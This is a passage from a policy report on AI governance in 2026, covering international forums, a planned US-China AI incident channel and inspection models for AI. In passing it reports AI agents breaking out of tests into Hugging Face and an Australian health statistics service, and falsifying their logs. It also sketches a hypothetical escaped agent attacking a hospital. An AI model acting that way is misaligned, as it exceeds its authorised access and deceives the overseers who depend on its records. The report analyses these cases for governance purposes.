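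The institutes have many of the skills an inspectorate would need. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, built the Zero Energy cyber range and has tested a model jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI. But the institutes usually need a developer's consent to examine a closed model before release. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI has voluntary agreements for such tests with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. When the White House set up an early-access scheme in June 2026, it put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. It is unclear whether this scheme will be linked to CAISI's agreements.

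China is not a member of the network, although it has its own association of testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai. The two sides could still compare methods without exposing secrets by running the same tests on an open-weight model that both can download. This would show whether American and Chinese testers mean the same thing when they call a capability dangerous, though it wouldn't uncover a hidden training run. Any agreed threshold would depend on that shared meaning.

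### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has written a legally binding treaty on AI. Governments that join must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and report their actions to a conference of the parties.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) excludes national defence altogether. A government may also exempt activities that protect its national security, provided they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

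Article 3 also lets governments choose between applying the treaty's obligations directly to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Since private companies build most frontier models, a government that chose the second option might change very little by joining.

In October 2026 the convention was four ratifications short of taking effect. The United States signed it under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify it because the Trump administration opposes international regulation. Even if all 21 signatories ratified it, the convention would have no inspectors and would not bind China.

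### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026. At least seven more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), and the total has since reached 38. In November, China became the first founding member to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

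It is unclear whether the agreement has the three ratifications it needs. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that Russia has accepted the agreement by government decree and says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026. But it gives the same date for the decree, so it may have confused the two. Members have begun to meet anyway.

China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico shortly before Trump's November visit (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). American membership looks unlikely. No G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*). India also stayed out, which Ludovika, a Hungarian university's publication, attributes partly to Pakistan's membership.

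At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian diplomat condemned American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. WAICO's mandate is civilian, so its members could do little about the complaint. An American government would still hesitate to join a body where it expected to hear more such complaints.

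Observers disagree about whether WAICO will matter. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a Brookings forum in July called it "more of an optics exercise". One of their arguments was that few African countries had taken part, but 10 of the 29 original signatories were African. Magliveras takes the organisation more seriously, pointing out that it could adopt legally binding principles without negotiating another treaty, and that the United Nations would find it hard to exclude an international organisation from its own AI talks. Guterres has already called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

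Magliveras is probably right about WAICO's legal potential, but the organisation looks unlikely to set strict safety rules, because China says it will focus on practical partnerships and capacity-building.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although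 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with no mention of military AI.

The most useful promise covers unreleased models. Developers committed to having a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so rules that applied only from release would not have covered them.

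Much of the rest of the Call requires little of developers. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with their existing arrangements. They acknowledge that users may strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but promise no specific action. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, and the French safety group CeSIA said that the Call lacked enforcement power.

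Even so, the Paris Call partly makes up for the US government's absence, because two of the leading American developers signed it. Companies had already made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, although the French presidency presented their involvement in the Paris Call as a first, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) ("Macron brings together governments and technology companies"). They can abandon the new commitments as freely as the earlier ones. Britain plans to make AI a leading topic of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would at least bring the subject before a group that includes both the United States and China.

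### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. If governments made those binding and hired staff to run them, they would have something close to a formal structure.

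The deadline has no legal force, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. Governments had not chosen his successor when he spoke. The timing could still work, because a year after Bridgetown the General Assembly will be in its 82nd session, when the panel and the Dialogue come up for review. A new Secretary-General who wanted a stronger mandate could ask for it then. American opposition would remain the main obstacle.

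The summit's statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

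### Whether so many forums help

When there are many forums, a slow one does not hold up the rest. The testing institutes, for example, were already measuring dangerous capabilities before the United Nations held its first Dialogue. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) favours cooperation domain by domain. Drawing on what he saw in Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argues that governments should handle safety and security through their own channels, because a summit that tries to cover everything produces diluted results. One participant at the Brookings forum thought the United Nations could coordinate the bodies that already exist.

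Although the forums are rivals, participants at Brookings saw their views of the risks converging, partly because so many officials now read the same two scientific reports.

The main argument against having many forums is that governments can choose the one with the weakest requirements. Suppose the Paris signatories agreed on a three-month test for loss of control, and WAICO then approved one that took a week. A country outside both groups could adopt the shorter test, tell its voters that it follows an international standard, and attract developers who want to move quickly.

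This is mostly a worry about the future, because none of the forums yet imposes a demanding duty that a government could escape by going elsewhere. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure AI supply chains, and the next month it signed the WAICO agreement. It could belong to both because neither required much of its members.

In one week of July 2026, the Dialogue, the UN's AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society overlapped in Geneva, and the Shanghai conference opened the week after. A small foreign ministry can't send experts to all of them. Several participants at the Brookings forum feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together deepen the division between American and Chinese camps.

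Having many forums probably does more good than harm while governments are still learning how to test models, since a bad method in one forum need not spread to the others. It is likely to become harmful once some forums impose serious duties. Governments could prepare now by agreeing on common definitions, which would commit them to very little. New York and California have done this on a small scale by coordinating how they define an AI incident, so that the reports they collect can be compared.

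### The four-part test applied

The forums with the widest membership exclude military AI, place no duties on governments, or both, while the smaller ones lack the United States, China or both. This is largely because of how governments create them. For the General Assembly to adopt a resolution without a vote, the text has to be acceptable to the members with the most to lose from it, including the states with advanced armies and leading AI companies. A smaller group can write stricter rules because reluctant states stay out, but then the rules don't apply to the states that would have had to change most.

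The Biological Weapons Convention is a partial exception, because it binds the United States, China and Russia in a military field. But the United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union, which faced no inspections, secretly expanded its own after signing the convention in 1972. Neither Washington nor Beijing shows any sign of giving up military AI.

As of December 2026, the forums compare as follows:

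| Forum | United States and China | Mandate | Duties on governments | Permanent staff | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts from both | Assessing evidence on civilian AI | None | Shared with other UN work | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Both | Discussing civilian AI | None | Shared with other UN work | None |
| AI summits | Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi | Chosen by each host | None | None | None |
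| Institute network | United States only | Methods for testing models | None | Employees of the member institutes | Tests, with developers' consent for closed models |
| Council of Europe convention | United States signed but has not ratified; China outside | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law, without defence | Yes, once in force | Council of Europe staff | Governments' own reports, once in force |
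| WAICO | China only | Cooperation on civilian AI | Annual contributions, once in force | Planned Secretariat | None known |
| Paris Call | Neither | Misuse and loss of control | None legally | None | None |
| Bridgetown summit | No standing membership | AI safety and access to AI | None | None | None |

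## Warning other governments of serious AI incidents

A government can warn a rival about an accident without letting in inspectors or slowing down its own companies, so a warning system should be one of the easier things to agree on. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish one for AI incidents. By early December, they had published no rules for using it, and it was unclear whether anyone could send a message through it yet.

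### How a warning system works

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital in Chengdu. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives an accidental attack on a hospital as an example of what the US and Chinese governments would probably want to cover.

Someone at the company has to detect that the agent has left the test and then tell the US government. Officials there compare the event with an agreed threshold for reporting. A low threshold can produce too many harmless alerts. If companies recorded 1,000 odd episodes a year and only five endangered another country, reporting them all would produce 199 harmless alerts for each useful one, and the people receiving them would soon stop reading carefully.

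If the event is serious enough, the Americans need a named contact in Beijing who can be reached at night and has authority to act. They also need a deadline, because officials who are still investigating can always find a reason to wait. Both sides must also know how to respond. For example, the Chinese might disconnect the hospital's network and hold off on retaliation while the company stops its agent.

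A telephone line provides only the recipient. If the company never notices the escape, or never reports it, the line stays silent.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the meeting as a mismatch. The US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

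The talks resumed only after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found unknown software vulnerabilities. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

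At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. Beijing had not yet replied.

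By the end of Xi's visit to Washington, China and the United States had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but early reports of a signed pact do not match the official texts. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two countries "agree to establish" the channel. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) has almost the same wording, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. Neither government's passage on AI mentions a signature, a separate document or a starting date. The Chinese list does mention a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, but the militaries had agreed only to conclude it "as soon as possible".

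The governments also described the dialogue differently. China expected the next exchange "in November 2026" and the White House "by November 2026". Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported China's Commerce Ministry as saying that He and Bessent had already held the first session during the September trade talks. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the US administration planned to hold the first talks in November. The White House's phrase "the next exchange" fits the Chinese version better.

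Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working.

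The Shenzhen meeting nine days later did not settle the question. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one general sentence in which Xi asked for more communication on AI safety, and nothing about the channel. The White House had not released its own account by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but Xinhua's account contains nothing about regulation, and Trump had told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed it.

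It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Korea Times had suggested that this might simply mean the presidents' meeting. But on 24 November, after that meeting, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), published by the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue begins"), from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave the date as 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of a session by 5 December. Officials may have met quietly, which would suit a technical discussion, or missed their first deadline.

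### What the two governments have not published

Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). La República's *EE.UU. y China abrirán un "canal de comunicación" para incidentes de IA* (2026) reports that response deadlines were also left unspecified. The governments have made public at most one of the five parts of a working system, the recipient of alerts.

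Even the choice of who would receive a warning is provisional. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writes that for now, by several accounts, the channel amounts to an open line between Bessent and He. Both men have authority that a junior duty officer would lack. But they also negotiate tariffs with each other, and their trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027, so a warning that arrived the week before might look like a bargaining move. The line would also have to keep working if either man left his job.

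Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to the dialogue to combine senior officials with experts, to avoid a repeat of Geneva. A minister alone might take a strange pattern of network traffic for an attack, but an expert could say within minutes whether it looked like a runaway test. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that such confusion is a risk as long as the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice.

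Officials also have not settled which line to use for which danger. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks news of an incident in a nuclear command system should reach both leaders quickly. A Treasury secretary is an unusual choice to carry that message, but the military memorandum was still unfinished in September, and Chinese officials did not answer the existing military hotline during the 2023 balloon crisis.

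Some specialists would settle for much less than a complete system. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks. That is a reasonable start, and a communication line without rules is better than none, but the people using it would have to invent the rules during an emergency.

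### Four older warning systems

The Washington-Moscow hotline began with even fewer rules. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link for "use in time of emergency". The link, a teleprinter connection, was working by the end of August. The memorandum required each government to deliver messages promptly to its own leader, but it did not require either government to send any.

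The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not take the flights for an intervention in the war. Nobody had drafted a threshold for that situation, but Johnson's staff saw how the flights might look from Moscow and explained them.

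In 1971, the two governments added duties through an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each must also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a similar risk. Because the duty covers unexplained incidents, a government does not have to finish its investigation before it calls.

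Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Soviet Union failed to warn other countries promptly about the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but Soviet authorities announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactive contamination that morning. The convention covers accidents at facilities run by private companies as well as by states, as an AI agreement would also have to.

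The International Health Regulations of 2005 have the most exact trigger for reporting. They require governments to keep a contact point available at all times, to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding that an event qualifies. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always qualify. For other events, officials answer four questions and must report if the answer to any two is yes.

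| Arrangement | What triggers a warning | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, as each leader judges it | The other leader | None for sending |
| US-Soviet agreement, 1971 | A possible nuclear detonation, or trouble with warning systems, that could create a risk of war | The other government | Immediately |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety abroad | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency | "Forthwith" |
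| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Two positive answers out of four, or a listed disease | The WHO | 24 hours after assessment |

The planned US-China channel most resembles the 1963 hotline. Bessent's proposal to report national security events would move it closer to the 1971 agreement, but that agreement describes physical events that officers can recognise on a screen, whereas each government can define "national security" as broadly or narrowly as it likes.

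### The health rules applied to an incident in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The company was running an internal training and evaluation exercise at the time and reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government learned of the intrusion in September.

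The four questions from the health regulations can be adapted to this case:

| Question in the regulations | Version for an AI incident | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | Did the incident do serious harm? | Probably not, on OpenAI's account |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Did the system do something its operators had not foreseen? | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could the same behaviour affect other countries? | Yes, since it had already crossed a border |
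| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Might other governments restrict the model? | Possibly |

Two clear yes answers are enough, so the incident would qualify even if it did no damage. That seems right, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later. Governments that had heard about the Medicare case in June might have asked harder questions about how the company was isolating its tests.

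The intrusion happened in June and Canberra heard about it in September, at least 63 days later. Under the health regulations, a government would have had 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to report it. But both periods begin only when the government learns of the event. If OpenAI did not tell Washington in June, or had not yet noticed the intrusion itself, even a US government that fully complied with the rules would have had nothing to report.

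The other thresholds might have missed the case. Bessent's test would probably exclude it, because an incident at a statistics portal with no known loss of patient data is hard to describe as a national security event. Even if the incident had qualified, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have reached the Australians.

### Why companies and governments hide incidents

A company that admits an accident may face lawsuits, lose customers and show criminals where its security is weak. Suppose admitting an incident does 10 units of harm to a company's finances or reputation, while being caught hiding it does 30. The company expects to lose less by staying silent whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below one in three. If a law raises the harm from being caught to 100 units, that threshold falls to one in ten.

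Soviet officials could not have kept Chernobyl secret for long because the wind carried radioactive material to Sweden. The evidence of what an AI agent has done is mostly in computer logs, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their logs. A concealed AI incident may therefore be much less likely to be exposed, which makes penalties for concealment more important.

Governments also have reason to keep quiet because a warning about an escaped agent can reveal what a secret laboratory is working on. A warning about another country's system can reveal how closely the sender has been watching. Triolo expects the US-China channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. One remedy is to limit the first message to a few facts the recipient needs to defend itself, such as which addresses the agent is using and how to block it, and to leave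 out how the model works.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested the health regulations. At the end of December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website and other open sources, not from a formal notification by Beijing. It asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but the first genome became public only on 11 January. Meanwhile, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues.

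Local officials were not candid despite the duty to report, and the WHO could not punish the delay. But the regulations let it act on unofficial reports and demand an answer. An AI agreement could include the same right to demand an answer. A targeted country such as Australia often detects an intrusion before the developer's government does, and a government that must reply within a day has to either tell the truth or lie in writing.

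Prompt reporting can also bring punishment. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expected its AI companies to lose export markets after every honest warning would have a similar reason not to report incidents. American aviation offers a partial solution. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA have generally escaped penalties from the aviation regulator. A similar rule for AI companies would have to exclude reckless conduct, or companies could avoid penalties for it by reporting it.

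### Reporting laws in California and New York

Triolo argues that both governments need domestic systems through which major AI companies report incidents before they can agree on when to notify each other. American states have started to build such systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general limit of 72 hours.

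These laws could supply information to an international channel, since California's office may pass reports to the federal government. Under New York's law, the company has 72 hours to report. If the federal government then followed the timing in the health regulations, it would have up to 48 hours to assess the incident and 24 more to send a notification. A foreign government would hear within about six days, or 18 under California's ordinary deadline, and either would have been much better for the Australian government.

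Six days is still too long for an attack in progress, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over a simulated company network in less than a day. A 72-hour window suits the investigation afterwards, when other governments want to know whether the same model could reach their systems. When an agent has not been contained, the 1971 standard is the right one, an immediate call with whatever facts are available.

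The definitions are a more serious problem than the deadlines. California's law covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. On the known facts, the Medicare intrusion fits neither description. New York has coordinated its definition with California's, so it probably has the same gap. Legislators had good reason to spare companies from reporting every minor fault, but unauthorised entry into a foreign government's computers is a more serious incident.

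Neither state can make the federal government forward a report to China or any other country, and no federal law requires AI companies to report such incidents. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Those rules mainly cover damage to the operator's own network, so a Chinese developer whose agent broke into someone else's network might not have to report it.

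### A pathogen or a missile

Yang objects to modelling an AI channel on the Washington-Moscow hotline. Unlike most AI risk, nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states, stay in known places and are controlled through a chain of command. Chinese models, for instance, handle about two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic in the Global South, and American companies use them too. On this view, a dangerous flaw could appear anywhere, like an infectious disease, and two leaders with a secure line would be poorly placed to notice it.

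The Australian case supports Yang's argument. The intrusion involved a private company and a country outside the US-China channel, and no leader had ordered it. The Australian government needed a routine report from people who understood the technology. Open-weight models strengthen the argument because a weakness in one may exist in thousands of copies whose owners the developer cannot identify.

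The comparison with disease has its own faults. Doctors in any country can examine a sick patient, but often only the developer has the records that explain what a closed model did. Unlike a virus, an AI model can also falsify its test results. And it would be difficult to persuade Washington to follow the WHO's example, since the United States withdrew from the organization in January 2026.

Yang accepts that the hotline fits the most urgent part of the problem. A 24-hour reporting rule would be useless after an intrusion into a nuclear command network. Leaders therefore need a hotline for the few incidents that could start a war, while technical agencies in many countries need to exchange reports about the much larger number of other incidents. The international network of AI testing institutes could begin exchanging these reports without a treaty. China's testing centres could exchange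 reports with the network from outside, without gaining access to anyone's models.

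## Inspection on the nuclear and chemical models

A government that receives a warning about an AI incident still has to take the sender's word for what happened, unless inspectors can check it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already send inspectors into countries' plants and laboratories to look for signs of banned weapons. Most proposals for a strict AI treaty borrow from at least one of them. How much these proposals can usefully borrow depends on whether AI involves anything inspectors can count, and on how much countries are willing to show their rivals.

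### How the IAEA counts uranium and plutonium

The IAEA opened in 1957 in a Vienna hotel. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) repeats a legend that staff reached the safeguards department through the laundry room. The department's work grew greatly after 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect. Under the treaty, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material, and in return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

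Each country starts by declaring its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Plant operators then keep accounts in which the opening stock, plus what arrives, minus what leaves, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements, and they leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

Nuclear inspectors measure material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Accounting alone can't always detect a loss that small. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, which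 is why seals and cameras matter.

Inspectors also cannot detect undeclared material by checking accounts. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must declare more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take swabs for traces of nuclear material. By the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency has concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material, declared or not, remained in peaceful use.

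The IAEA's nuclear inspections cost surprisingly little. The agency has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, according to its *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. The IAEA assigns about €172 million of that to safeguards. By comparison, ten thousand H100 chips, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago, cost about $310 million in 2025. But members pay late. In June 2026, more than half had not paid that year's contributions, and the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

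Iran is the IAEA's most serious current failure. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that inspectors have not had access to the key sites since the attacks, and nobody outside Iran can confirm where the uranium is. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026).

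The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that when the Council met in October to discuss the matter, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda. Other governments know how much uranium is unaccounted for because inspectors had counted it, but better counting would not have solved the political problem of getting the inspectors back in.

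Another weakness of the NPT as a model for AI is that the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open all their nuclear material to inspection. They have volunteered some civilian sites, and the IAEA visits a few of them. An AI inspectorate would most need access to the United States and China, which are both among these five.

### How the OPCW inspects chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, places the same duties on all 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia. It bans all toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless the owner holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. To make the ban easier to check, the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar general-purpose ban but no inspectors.

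| List | Example | Peaceful use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | No more than one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | Declaration and inspection above set amounts |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, possible inspection above 200 |

The OPCW has roughly 500 staff and spends around €80 million a year. On a routine inspection, its inspectors visit a declared plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. The visit concerns only the declared activity, so the company need not show them everything. OPCW inspectors also watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023.

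The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspicions about undeclared sites. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and it can cover sensitive equipment or switch off computer screens. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

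No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might face a demand for an inspection in return. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, even if the treaty requires it. If an AI treaty copied the challenge inspection provision, governments might not use it there either.

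Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which an international mission removed or destroyed. The OPCW's experts kept finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Inspection eliminated a large arsenal, but the government had kept or remade enough chemical weapons to continue deadly attacks.

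### What an AI inspector would count

An inspector cannot weigh or seal a trained model, its training data or the ideas behind a better algorithm. That leaves advanced chips to inspect, and only a few companies can make them. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

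Inspectors who count a country's chips can estimate how much training it could do. An H100 can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would therefore perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in South Korea and California, they would need 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 29 days.

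The same sum gives the time to reach other limits:

| Training limit | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

An inspector who visited the largest cluster every two months could miss an entire run of 10^26 FLOP, so large sites would need continuous monitoring. A strict limit is also harder to enforce than a loose one. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could probably ignore a hidden site with 1,000 chips, which would need eight years to reach that limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the same site could exceed it within a month.

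Engineers have only slowly reduced the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantities for decades. The computation needed for a dangerous AI model could fall much faster, and negotiators would need to keep lowering the limit. If better methods cut that requirement to a tenth, 1,000 chips could do in 289 days the work that had needed 10,000 chips for the same time, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

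### Which checks are ready

Someone inspecting a known data centre has to find out whether the chips are doing what their owner declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do this and to look for undeclared computing:

- Security features built into the chips, which could record what the chips do.
- Devices that intercept the data passing between chips.
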